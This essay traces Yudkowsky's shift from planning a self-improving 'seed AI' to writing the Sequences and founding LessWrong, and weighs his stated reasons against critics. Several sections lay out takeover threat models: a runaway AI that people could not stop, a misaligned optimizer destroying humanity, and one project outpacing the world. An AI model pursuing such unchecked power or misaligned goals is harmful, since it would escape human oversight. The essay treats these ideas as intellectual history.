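# Eliezer Yudkowsky's move from building AI to writing about rationality, 2006–2009

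## The plan to build a self-improving AI, 2000–2006

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The institute, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, set out to build a machine that would make itself smarter than any human. Between late 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky spent most of his effort on essays about human reasoning, which he published first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, a community site he founded in 2009. The essays are known as the Sequences, and the people who gathered around the two sites are known as the rationalist community.

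Yudkowsky had originally meant to build a "seed AI", a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry credits to him. A seed AI rewrites its own program, and each rewrite makes it a slightly better programmer for the next one. The first version would not have to be very intelligent. Whether the process speeds up or stalls depends on how much each round adds to the next. The idea that it would speed up predates Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser and Helm, who both later worked for the institute, trace this "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1959, 1965 and 1970. On this view, a self-improving machine could become so much more powerful than people that they could not stop it from achieving its goals.

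### The plan of 2000

On January 1, 2000, when he was twenty, Yudkowsky posted a plan for reaching the Singularity to three mailing lists (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) used the term to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human, and he assumed his readers wanted one. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that AI therefore had to come first. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005, but meant both as goals rather than forecasts. He described the target as "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", and he allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly.

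Yudkowsky planned to start with tools. A nonprofit with one or two full-time developers would pay for a prototype, and volunteers would then develop the core AI architecture, Aicore, in the open, as volunteers had developed Linux. The plan included a new programming language, Flare. He wanted outside help because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project to build on a realistic budget.

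Yudkowsky's plan relied on an industry to give volunteers a reason to take part. He proposed starting with an intelligent debugger, and later a programming language with some common sense. He argued that humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a programmer works like a blind painter, and even a modest AI that specialized in source code could be an enormous help. By his figure, information technology made up half of US capital spending. He expected that a tool that cut the cost of software would sell, and that companies would build on it and feed their improvements and computing power back into the shared core.

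Once the core was good enough, the institute would fund a final project to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers as the "Last Program". The AI would start out less intelligent than its makers and redesign itself repeatedly, each time using whatever intelligence it had gained, until it could decide for itself what to do next.

Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done things in game-playing and chip design that no human had done. He believed his own designs could at least match Eurisko, and that this would be enough for the early stages. But Eurisko dated from around the start of the 1980s and had not led to an intelligence explosion.

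Yudkowsky thought private foundations might fund the open-source project at first, and Silicon Valley millionaires later. If hostile laws made work in the United States too awkward, he thought the project could move to Australia or, "if necessary, China".

### From an industry to a small team

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the institute in Georgia on July 27, 2000, and Brian Atkins provided the startup funding. On its first Form 990, the yearly tax filing of a US nonprofit, the institute gave its primary purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. According to Timelines, the institute kept that statement of purpose until 2007. In April 2001, Yudkowsky announced that donors could now deduct their gifts from their taxes (Yudkowsky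 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*).

By then he had already dropped much of the plan, marking large parts of it obsolete on September 1, 2000, five weeks after the founding. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. He had come to think the job might take fewer resources than he had supposed, and he kept the AI industry only as a fallback.

Yudkowsky explained the retreat from open source in July 2001, in the mailing-list thread *question for the singularity institute people*. He wrote that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. It also needs running code that does something cool, and an AI might not do that for a very long time. He added that open source suits a loosely distributed team, while an AI would probably need a very tightly knit one. In another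 message he predicted that the work would take "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team".

In his original plan, Yudkowsky had considered the task too large for a single team and meant to spread the work across an industry. Now the nature of the task seemed to require a single small team, so a great deal depended on who its members were.

Yudkowsky intended two long papers to supply the theory. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and analyzed how AI psychology would differ from human psychology. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he circulated in draft in April 2002, described human thinking as a set of levels of organization and did not propose different levels for the machine. A reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether he was keeping too close to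 the human pattern. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers, who would not understand it while building it. He disowned that reply in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 post, comparing it to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers.

On July 23, 2001, the institute also announced the development of Flare, a programming language for building the AI, under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. The project's statement of goals, which the blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) reproduces, promised solutions to problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". The institute canceled Flare in 2003. On a recruiting page from the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that the team would probably end up working in Java.

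### The change of mind

Yudkowsky was at first in a hurry to build AI because he thought that a superintelligence would work out what was right by itself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of the 2008 posts, he reconstructed the argument he had made for this in 1997.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect which action has the highest expected value. One may as well act as if life has meaning. Humans had failed to discover what that meaning was, so they needed a superintelligence to discover it. He assumed that any mind that discovered it would feel bound to act on it. He concluded that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, and that it would arrive at the right goals without anyone having to specify them.

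The error is in the assumption about being bound, not in the arithmetic. Yudkowsky had treated "an argument that would compel any mind whatever" as if it meant the same as "right" in the ordinary human sense. A machine could be extremely capable and not be motivated by human morality at all. Yudkowsky had not seen this, and his strategy from 1996 to 2000, as he described it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, was to get a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible, by every method that looked like it might work.

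Friendly AI began as a fix to this plan. *That Tiny Note of Discord* recounts that in 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the work, was presumably one of them. Yudkowsky did not want to "taint the ethics of our cooperation", so he began to work out how programmers might give an AI a fallback morality. In 2001 he still intended the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

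In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that a plot device led him to abandon his old view. He was writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that forced events toward a particular outcome, with no mind or evolution involved. He asked what this effect had in common with human intelligence and natural selection, and answered that all three were "optimization processes", his term for anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An AI of this kind needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes. If the function is changed, the same machine will steer toward a different outcome just as competently. It will not aim for what is right unless someone has built that aim into it.

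He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly, it would have converted everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realization to late 2002. He decided that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code", which he thought greatly lowered a person's standing among people who hoped to build general AI. He also gave up his earlier argument that a project which slowed down for safety would lose to one that did not. He now thought that he "was not being graded on a curve" and that even the best available project could still kill everyone.

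The date is uncertain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". The Alignment Forum's page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final step in 2003. He was also recalling the whole story about six years later, and wrote that he could not stand to read his old work. Still, what he and the institute published in 2003 and 2004 fits his account reasonably well.

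His 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains why the new view demanded more of the builders. He wrote that an AI that learned to make humans smile might be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Building an AI that wipes out humanity is easier than building one that does what its programmers intend, and he listed ways a team could do it. The team could try out designs until it found a few things that worked, then combine them without knowing why they worked. It could use something like directed evolution, which does not keep the machine's target fixed as the program changes. Or it could have a theory good enough to keep a target fixed through every rewrite with near certainty, but not understand enough to choose a target that did what the programmers thought it did.

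Builders of a Friendly AI would have to avoid every one of these failures, probably on the first attempt, so they couldn't rely on trial and error as programmers normally do. Before building the AI, they would need a theory and people capable of producing one.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed with that order of work in a comment under the 2008 post. He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AI, in which case Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that the two problems were one, since doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He had already found basic problems that other builders wanted to skip, and they looked to him like "automatic killers". This answers Legg's first point better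 than his second, because a careful group that is also slow protects nobody unless the faster groups adopt its results.

### Looking for programmers

On April 30, 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book on rationality. On that year's recruiting page, "So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer", he wrote that some tasks could be split off from the deep AI issues, which might leave a limited number of places for "nongeniuses". He expected tight competition for those places too, and asked for programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output". He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not hold one against a candidate. He said much of the page was there "for the express purpose of scaring people away".

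*Yudkowsky and MIRI* reported in 2017 that a machine-learning researcher had cited the page as clearly the work of a crank. When asked about this, Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said he saw it more as a scientist sees an outdated paper than as something to retract.

In May 2004, Tyler Emerson, who had been the institute's executive director for about two months, reported on its progress in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin (Emerson 2004). He wrote that the theoretical framework for the seed AI, which grew out of *Levels of Organization*, was nearly complete, but that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness. Building had not started because the institute's policy barred any project with a major potential for existential risk from beginning until there was proof that it would turn out well for humanity. The development team had two confirmed members, including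 Yudkowsky.

Emerson was asking for money and recruits, so his optimism about the framework is less reliable. His admission that construction had not begun is easier to believe, because he had good reason to report more progress. The institute still called the software project its centerpiece and wanted engineers who could start at once, so "stop" in late 2002 had not meant giving up on building an AI.

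Less than a year before the original plan's preferred completion date, the project had very little money. The bulletin lists $8,600 in single gifts for March and April, $7,000 of it from one donor, and monthly donations totaling $280. Emerson was seeking donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and one donor had so far pledged $2,000.

### California and Peter Thiel

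On February 2, 2005, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the Silicon Valley millionaires whom Yudkowsky had counted on in his plan. One of them, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, agreed to match donations up to $100,000 in a drive that ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006. Donors reached the limit, ten times that of the 2004 appeal, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on February 13.

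Emerson, who ran the institute, wrote in an email that Thiel was "very impressed by our vision and objectives, and especially by Yudkowsky's work". The blog Fight Aging! quoted the email in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. Thiel may have explained his interest differently. The work Emerson meant was writing. For 2005, Timelines lists an essay by Yudkowsky on what makes a good explanation, and chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks.

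## What the records show he and the institute did, 2006–2009

Yudkowsky was writing about reasoning before he had a blog. Timelines lists his 2003 introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and his 2006 essay *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*. He had a blog where he could publish regularly from November 2006, and he wrote for it almost every day from August 2007.

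### Overcoming Bias

Robin Hanson opened Overcoming Bias on November 20, 2006 with a post on how to join. Three days later, a blog notice headed *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) described the site as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky among its founders. Overcoming Bias' *About* page acknowledges several supporting organizations but says none of them paid anyone to blog.

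Hanson, the chief editor, is an economist at George Mason University who previously worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page lists 48 posts from the blog's first 25 days. Hanson wrote 24 of them, the computer scientist Hal Finney nine, and Yudkowsky five.

Yudkowsky stayed an occasional contributor for a while. About 55 of his posts survive from the eight months before August 2007. They cover subjects such as humility, lotteries and why politics makes people reason badly. He wrote only eight of them from December to February, then 30 in March and April.

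Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he had blogged daily from August 2007 through May 2009. He suspected that he could write faster if he made himself publish every day, and he called the experiment "a smashing success". The post dates support his account of daily posting. He published 27 posts in the first 28 days of August 2007 and still averaged about one a day in February 2009, though some of those were collections of quotations or site notices. The last few months of daily posts appeared on LessWrong.

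He also reported around a quarter-million pageviews a month. He had given the same figure in November 2008 for Overcoming Bias as a whole, so it includes Hanson's readers.

### How the Sequences fit together

A typical post from the summer of 2007 takes two to four minutes to read. Yudkowsky called the material "heavily interdependent", recommended reading it in chronological order, and published a graph showing which posts relied on which.

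Yudkowsky's early posts were about evidence and how people avoid changing their minds. He then wrote about how words mislead, followed by reductionism (roughly, the view that things like heat and minds consist of simpler parts with nothing extra added) and quantum physics. In the second half of 2008 he turned to ethics and his own history with AI, and that winter to what a future worth living in would be like. About half of the essays belonged to named sequences, according to Bensinger's *Original Sequences*.

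Four posts from a single month show how he built one post on another. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, from July 28, 2007, he argued that a belief should lead people to expect particular observations. Someone who knows how fast falling objects accelerate can predict where the second hand of a watch will be when a bowling ball dropped from a roof hits the ground. A student who learns from an English professor that a writer is "post-utopian" may not be able to predict anything from it.

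*Fake Explanations*, from August 20, applied this test to science lessons. A teacher shows physics students a metal plate next to a radiator, and the side nearer the radiator is cooler. Some students suggest heat conduction as the cause. The teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. The students would have offered "heat conduction" whichever side had been warm, so the phrase ruled nothing out and explained nothing.

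Six days later, *The Futility of Emergence* applied the argument to intelligence. People often said that intelligence "emerges" from the interaction of neurons. Yudkowsky argued that anyone told this would make the same predictions as someone told only that intelligence comes from neurons.

The next post in the series, *Say Not "Complexity"*, was about building AI. Yudkowsky had asked Marcello Herreshoff, a student, how a machine might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Herreshoff began to say that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another, and Yudkowsky stopped him. Herreshoff was using the word in place of a step that neither of them knew how to program. When the two later worked together, they made a habit of saying "magic" at such points to remind themselves that they had not solved the problem.

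By the fourth post, Yudkowsky had turned the rule about predictions into a working guide for AI design, and a reader who started there would have missed most of the reasons for it. Readers found the pace hard. When he proposed in November 2008 to post less often, many welcomed it, some because they had a backlog of posts to read.

In 2015 the institute published the Sequences as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with 333 essays in 26 sequences and six books, by LessWrong's count. The collection adds some posts that had never belonged to a sequence and leaves out some of the original ones, so he wrote well over 333 in total.

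### The debate with Hanson

Hanson edited the blog where Yudkowsky wrote about AI, but disagreed with his views on the subject. The two debated them in a long exchange of posts in November and December 2008. On the institute's blog, Vermeer described the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one project could get so far ahead that the rest of the world could not catch up.

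Hanson argued from economic history. Growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and he thought machine intelligence might well cause another jump. But no single village or firm had taken over the world either time, because others copied the innovations or bought the products. He expected AI to progress the same way, through a very large number of small improvements spread over many firms that traded with one another.

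He also asked readers to imagine a company that used its own tools to make better tools. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something like this in the 1960s. Engelbart's work was important, but his group did not outpace the economy.

Yudkowsky replied in the post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that better software had helped Engelbart's team work faster but had not improved their brains, which designed the next round of tools. An AI that rewrote its own program would be improving the system that designed the next round of changes. He thought this process would most likely either stall or lead to runaway growth. Steady growth that people could follow would require the gain from each round to fall within a narrow range, and he saw no reason why it should. The first project to pass the threshold for runaway growth might leave all others behind in weeks or less.

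Much of the dispute was about what makes a mind capable. If capability comes mostly from a few general insights, a small team might find them and win, but it has no such advantage if a mind needs a vast stock of knowledge. Hanson favored the second view and defended Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer piece by piece. Douglas Lenat, who created Cyc, had earlier written Eurisko, the program that Yudkowsky considered his best example of a seed AI in 2000.

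Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that nobody had tested on ordinary cases. This was a fair criticism, since no program had ever improved itself in the way Yudkowsky described, and Eurisko had stalled. But Hanson's record of past growth covered only human beings, whose brains stayed much the same throughout, and Yudkowsky was arguing about what happens when that stops being true.

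The AI industry that Yudkowsky had planned in 2000 was much closer to Hanson's picture than what he was defending by 2008.

### The founding of LessWrong

In early 2008, in *Penguicon & Blook*, Yudkowsky set himself an August deadline for the long sequences, after which he would write shorter posts and turn the material into books. On November 17, just before the debate, he wrote in *Whither OB?* that he was "way over schedule" and would stop posting daily. He also told readers that Hanson planned to cut back after the debate.

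Yudkowsky saw three options for Overcoming Bias: find about seven good authors to write a post a week each, let readers contribute, or close the blog and keep the archive online. He pointed out that a reader, Kai Chang, had written its most popular post, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. Yudkowsky preferred to keep the blog going with fewer posts and start a community site alongside it. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay for software if necessary.

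Several readers warned that sites run by user votes get worse as they grow, and gave Digg as an example. Another suggested adapting Reddit's source code, which had recently become public. A developer who joined Tricycle Developments in January 2009 spent the following weeks turning that code into *Less Wrong*, a blogging platform with voting and "karma", the points that users earn from one another's votes. It was the developer's first project in the programming language Python, according to *My First New Site is Live* (2009).

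The best date for LessWrong's launch is February 26, 2009, for the site and March 5 for the community blog that Yudkowsky had proposed. Accounts range from February 1 to early March. February 1 is almost certainly too early, because on January 27 Yudkowsky still expected one or two weeks of work. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* says the beta opened on February 26. *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story* announced the launch and explained that only administrators could post for the time being, while everyone else tried out registration and commenting. LessWrong dates that post February 25, but *My First New Site is Live* puts the launch on a Thursday, and February 26 was a Thursday. The archived front page of Overcoming Bias (2009) shows that posting opened to other users on March 5, which fits the EA Forum's "early March".

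The editors of Overcoming Bias had decided who could post and had deleted comments they thought too poor. On LessWrong, any user whose comments had earned 20 upvotes could publish, and readers voted on both posts and comments. Yudkowsky told one persistent critic that he looked forward to downvoting his comments instead of deleting them. The editors still chose which posts to promote to the front page. According to a later version of LessWrong's About page, the site hid comments with a score of minus three or lower from most readers. By the time posting opened, Hanson and two newer writers, Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon, had already published on the site.

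The original plan was for Overcoming Bias to serve as LessWrong's front page and carry its best posts. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom changed the plan around the time of the launch. The sites instead became sister sites, each listing the other's five latest posts in its sidebar. Yudkowsky moved his old essays to LessWrong as its first content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

LessWrong's About page listed the Future of Humanity Institute as its sponsor, but the Singularity Institute counted the site among its own accomplishments for 2009, partly because the institute recruited people there.

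### Work on AI

The institute continued to describe itself as a builder of AI. In its Form 990 for 2007, it gave its purpose as "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can handle problems of every kind, as people do. Timelines quotes the filing, which also listed the aims of supporting new research and fostering a research community working on general and Friendly AI. The institute used the same wording in 2008 and 2009.

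The new wording widens the institute's purpose from building one machine to supporting a field, but it does not mention human rationality. The community it describes consists of AI researchers, so the filing is weak evidence that the institute had adopted Yudkowsky's blogging as its mission.

The institute also funded work on building AI. In 2007 it made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. The company Novamente donated a large body of code and designs from 2001 to 2007. In the summer of 2008, Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog.

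OpenCog was a strange project for the institute to support. Yudkowsky had given up on open source for AI by 2001, and by Emerson's account in 2004 the institute required proof of a good outcome before it started anything that might endanger humanity. Nobody had such a proof in 2008. Perhaps the institute thought OpenCog was too far from success to be dangerous, or perhaps it had relaxed the rule. Goertzel's role was narrow, since all his work for the institute concerned OpenCog. The institute lost interest in the project after Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

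Yudkowsky's own research was theoretical. He mentioned in *Say Not "Complexity"* that he had worked on AI theory with Herreshoff for a year, which must have been before August 2007. The two also worked together in summers. Timelines records the institute's staff and publications in some detail but lists nothing by the pair from these years, so it is hard to tell how much they achieved.

Much of what the institute did was organize events and programs rather than build AI or develop theory. It held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in May 2006, and others in 2007, 2008 and 2009. It began a summer intern program in 2008 and a program for visiting fellows in 2009. It also started a blog in 2007, which Yudkowsky described as "fairly defunct" by early 2008.

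*Penguicon & Blook* set out Yudkowsky's schedule for moving from blog posts to ebooks to a popular book. The schedule did not include programming an AI, and a reader asked whether he had a rough plan for when he would start. He had stopped short of writing code several years earlier, so the essays took time mainly from theory, which he cut back to part of the year. Building AI remained the institute's stated purpose throughout these years, but the only large program it is known to have backed was Goertzel's, which was based on code from outside the institute.

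## His stated reasons, and the objections made at the time

Several years before he had a blog, Yudkowsky began explaining why he wanted to teach people to reason, and he was still explaining it in 2011. His explanations from before the blog are better evidence of his intentions, because he did not yet know that his writing would find an audience.

In November 2002, around the time he decided he was not ready to write code, Yudkowsky was looking for donors to fund his fellowship at the institute. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, he counted "building a Singularity movement" among the goals on which the fellowship had already made substantial progress. He already saw gathering people as part of his job, but he was gathering people who wanted a Singularity, and could have recruited them without teaching them anything about evidence or bias.

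According to Timelines, Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list post on April 30, 2003 that he hoped to attract programmers with a book covering "the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality". That would put the idea three and a half years before Overcoming Bias opened, and would make it a recruiting plan from the start. However, this evidence comes from a secondary summary with a few quoted phrases, not from the post itself. Timelines also made the connection between the book and the Sequences itself, and qualified it with "presumably".

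His practical reason for posting daily, that it would make him write faster, explains the pace of the Sequences but not their subject.

In the spring of 2009, as the daily posts were coming to an end, he gave a fuller account in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, on the site Read the Sequences. He wrote that "after years of bogging down" he had thrown up his hands and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programmer's word. He meant that the job he wanted to do depended on another one, which he had to do first. He didn't specify what had bogged down. The institute was short of recruits, money and theory in 2004, so any of the three could have been the problem.

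In a 2011 interview, a mathematician who had followed Yudkowsky's work asked him how he would now describe his goals, since he seemed to be starting a community of people who wanted to reason better. Yudkowsky answered that his long-term goals had not changed and that he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to reach them. But he said he had spent a few years trying and failing to get other people involved, and had realized that he needed to go back and explain the basics. This suggests that "bogging down" referred to problems with recruiting and support. By 2011, though, he knew that LessWrong had worked as a community, which may have made the decision look more deliberate than it was.

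Someone who followed his AI work could easily have missed the plan at the time. In December 2009, a LessWrong reader told him they would have paid attention earlier if they had known recruiting was one of his reasons. When the blog started, the reader had wondered why he was talking so much about human biases, which seemed less interesting than the Singularity.

### The argument for teaching rationality first

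Put together, the statements of 2009 and 2011 amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The case for working on Friendly AI depends on several ideas that most people have never met.
2. People who lack those ideas reject the case, or prefer a charity that appeals to them more.
3. Teaching the ideas directly will produce more supporters and researchers than arguing about AI with people who lack them.
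4. Some of the people who learn them will choose other causes, and this is an acceptable loss.

In the interview he named three of the ideas. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for many. The affect heuristic is judging something by the feeling it produces. Marginal expected utility is the good that one more dollar or hour would do, with each possible result weighted by its probability. He said an audience that didn't know these ideas would always prefer a charity for cute kittens with rare diseases.

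His standard example of scope insensitivity, in a 2007 post of that name, came from a study by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

The payment was 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds, so the amount per bird fell from four cents to about a twentieth of a cent. Yudkowsky passed on the explanation that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, which the number of birds hardly affects, and pay according to how that picture makes them feel.

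This is good evidence that people who hear a number may not use it. It is less clear which group got the answer wrong, since the first group may have offered too much or the last too little. Each group saw only one number, so nobody in the study knowingly valued 200,000 birds at little more than 2,000 birds. The payments were also hypothetical.

Getting from the birds to a donation for AI research takes several more steps. Suppose a sum of money could either save 100 lives for certain or pay for research that might prevent the deaths of seven billion people. If the research would lower the chance of that disaster by one in ten million, it would save 700 lives on average and be the better choice. If it would lower the chance by one in a billion, it would save only seven. Learning about the birds might lead a person who ignores scope to do this calculation, but it would not help them estimate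 the probability or decide whether this particular institute would make the disaster less likely at all.

Yudkowsky defended losing some recruits to other causes by arguing that those causes would lose some to him. He thought that atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana, for instance, both needed an audience that could face an uncomfortable fact. If each group used the same material to teach a little general rationality alongside its own message, every group would gain some of the people the others had taught. "You can't capture all the value you create", he wrote, and he thought that trying to do so could be harmful. A group that refused to share could be left out of the common material. He called this an "idealistic and future-facing thought", and it depends on other movements doing some of the teaching.

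The same essay contains advice that fits badly with what he wrote about kittens. The incoming president of an unnamed organization (probably Michael Vassar, who took over at the Singularity Institute that February) had told him that it had little success with the message "This is the best thing you can do". The X Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for feats of technology, had done far better by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky agreed, writing that people are nothing like maximizers of expected utility, and that claiming to be the best cause requires much more proof and invites comparisons that sap motivation. He wanted supporters of different causes to make such claims only in special forums.

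If that is right, most donors will never choose AI research because of a calculation, and a course of several hundred essays is a roundabout way to reach them. The lessons make more sense for the few people who would change their plans after following the calculation. He also did not follow the advice himself. In the 2011 interview, he said that no other problem realistically competed with keeping an AI's goals stable, judged by impact, leverage and how few people worked on it.

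### Whether better reasoning leads to his conclusion

The argument assumes that people who reason better will tend to agree with Yudkowsky about AI. Hanson is an awkward case because he knew the ideas Yudkowsky thought people were missing and took machine intelligence seriously, yet in their 2008 debate he still rejected the sudden, local takeoff that made Yudkowsky's project so urgent.

Hanson's dissent shows that someone can have all the background and still disagree with Yudkowsky. He is only one economist, so his example doesn't show what most people would conclude. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that the lessons raise the share of people who agree with him. The two men disagreed about how fast an AI would improve, and lessons on scope insensitivity couldn't settle that question.

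Replying that Hanson must have reasoned badly somewhere would mean that no disagreement could ever count against the argument. A commenter on LessWrong complained in 2009 that some readers of Overcoming Bias did something similar, calling it a bias when other people disagreed with them. Yudkowsky himself said in the interview that people can be rational only while they are still choosing a side, and he had chosen his side on AI years before he wrote the Sequences. That is a reason to ask whether the lessons were neutral, though it doesn't make them wrong.

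The Sequences were not neutral about AI. *Say Not "Complexity"* used the design of an AI to teach a general point about explanation, and by late 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about AI directly. A reader who finished the Sequences and agreed with him about AI might have learned to reason better and then worked out the same conclusions, or might just have found his essays on AI convincing.

In one of the essays that *The Craft and the Community* summarizes, Yudkowsky asked what a teacher could teach, without ever mentioning religion, that would raise people's general standard of reasoning so far that religion "went underwater". A similar test for his own cause would be to teach people about evidence and probability without mentioning AI, and see how many came to share his view of it. The Sequences could not provide that test because they also discussed AI.

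It was also hard to know whether the teaching improved anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself in spring 2009, in his essays on building a community around rationality. He compared such a community to a martial arts school whose students never have a real fight and have to trust the teacher. He also compared it to psychotherapy, where he thought schools multiplied because nobody could measure which ones worked and people won prestige by founding new ones and attracting students.

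He wanted several kinds of tests. A teacher might prove a method by succeeding at something difficult in the real world, such as running a hedge fund, though this wouldn't show which part of the method was responsible. To compare methods, researchers would need a measure they could apply to each of a hundred students. An organization choosing people would need a test that candidates couldn't game. In another essay, he pointed out that theorems about ideal reasoning apply to perfect reasoners and don't guarantee that someone whose reasoning improves a little will do better.

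By his own account, Yudkowsky had no established way in 2009 to show that reading his essays made people more rational, let alone better at AI research.

### Researchers, donors and better reasoning

Yudkowsky's statements mix three aims, each suited to a different audience: finding researchers, finding donors, and improving people's reasoning for its own sake. He needed only a handful of researchers, but they had to be exceptional. Donors could be ordinary people with money to spare, and the more of them the better. Anyone could benefit from thinking more clearly.

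In 2003 he was looking for programmers. The kitten example is about donors, and so is *Money: The Unit of Caring*, one of the 2009 community essays. In it he argued that professionals usually help a cause more by working at their own trade and donating than by volunteering for unskilled work. The essay on religion is about society as a whole. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, at the end of that series, he hoped other people would develop the parts of rationality he had neglected, such as willpower, group coordination and teaching, but he did not ask them to work on AI.

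The institute took the narrower view. In February 2011, its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell that their "evangelism" was a way of "laying the groundwork for building an FAI [Friendly AI] team in the future" (GiveWell, 2011).

A plan with all three aims is hard to judge, because nearly any result serves one of them. A reader who becomes a careful doctor and never thinks about AI again is a success for better reasoning but a failure for the institute. Someone who donates every year may have learned little about rationality. If the real purpose was to assemble a team that could solve Friendly AI, the number of capable researchers matters much more than the number of readers or even the amount of money raised, which are only indirect signs of progress.

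### The objections of December 2009

Some readers judged him by his work on AI. In December 2009 mormon2, in *A question of rationality*, asked why Yudkowsky was writing a book on rationality when donors paid him to research Friendly AI. By this account, he had discarded most of his earlier designs for Friendly AI and was now working mainly on the book. mormon2 argued that he should have been working on Friendly AI if it was as urgent as he claimed, and that the world was presumably not at stake if he could take a break.

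Several commenters replied that the problem might instead be too hard for Yudkowsky alone. He couldn't make people more intelligent, but he could perhaps make some intelligent people more rational and recruit a few of them. One commenter asked mormon2 how much of his life Yudkowsky should spend writing if every six months of writing caused ten smart people to work on the problem.

On those figures, the writing was easily worth the time. If each of the ten worked for one year at a fifth of Yudkowsky's effectiveness, he would gain two years of his own work in return for half a year. With only one such recruit, he would gain about ten weeks for the same half year. The commenter only supposed that there would be ten. mormon2 answered that Yudkowsky should publish his mathematics and look for the best people directly, and that LessWrong itself showed that a blog did not attract the right ones.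 Neither gave a count of actual recruits.

Another defender thought the timing made sense. Yudkowsky was 30 and believed his powers might decline after 40, and people say it takes ten years to become an expert. If Friendly AI needed unusual ways of thinking, the defender argued, this was his one chance to find and train people. A commenter called Tiiba gave a different reason, that AI designers must be unusually good at noticing their own mistakes. On this view, the essays might make the work safer even if they recruited nobody, as long as AI designers read them.

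The most informative exchange was about hiring. One commenter said that Yudkowsky had struggled to find anyone to work with who did not immediately set out to do something stupid, and that he was writing in the hope of finding someone better. A reply credited Vassar with being much better at recruiting, and said that the institute could now expand at a decent rate with more money. Yudkowsky added that for work on the core problem of Friendly AI, "yes, we have a huge H.R. problem". He clarified that he had not hired researchers who then failed. He said that avoiding basic mistakes was only the minimum, and that the work required people far above it.

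He wrote this about three years after the blog opened. By then the institute was drawing visiting fellows from LessWrong, so the writing was helping to staff its general programs, but by his own account it had not yet produced the people he most needed.

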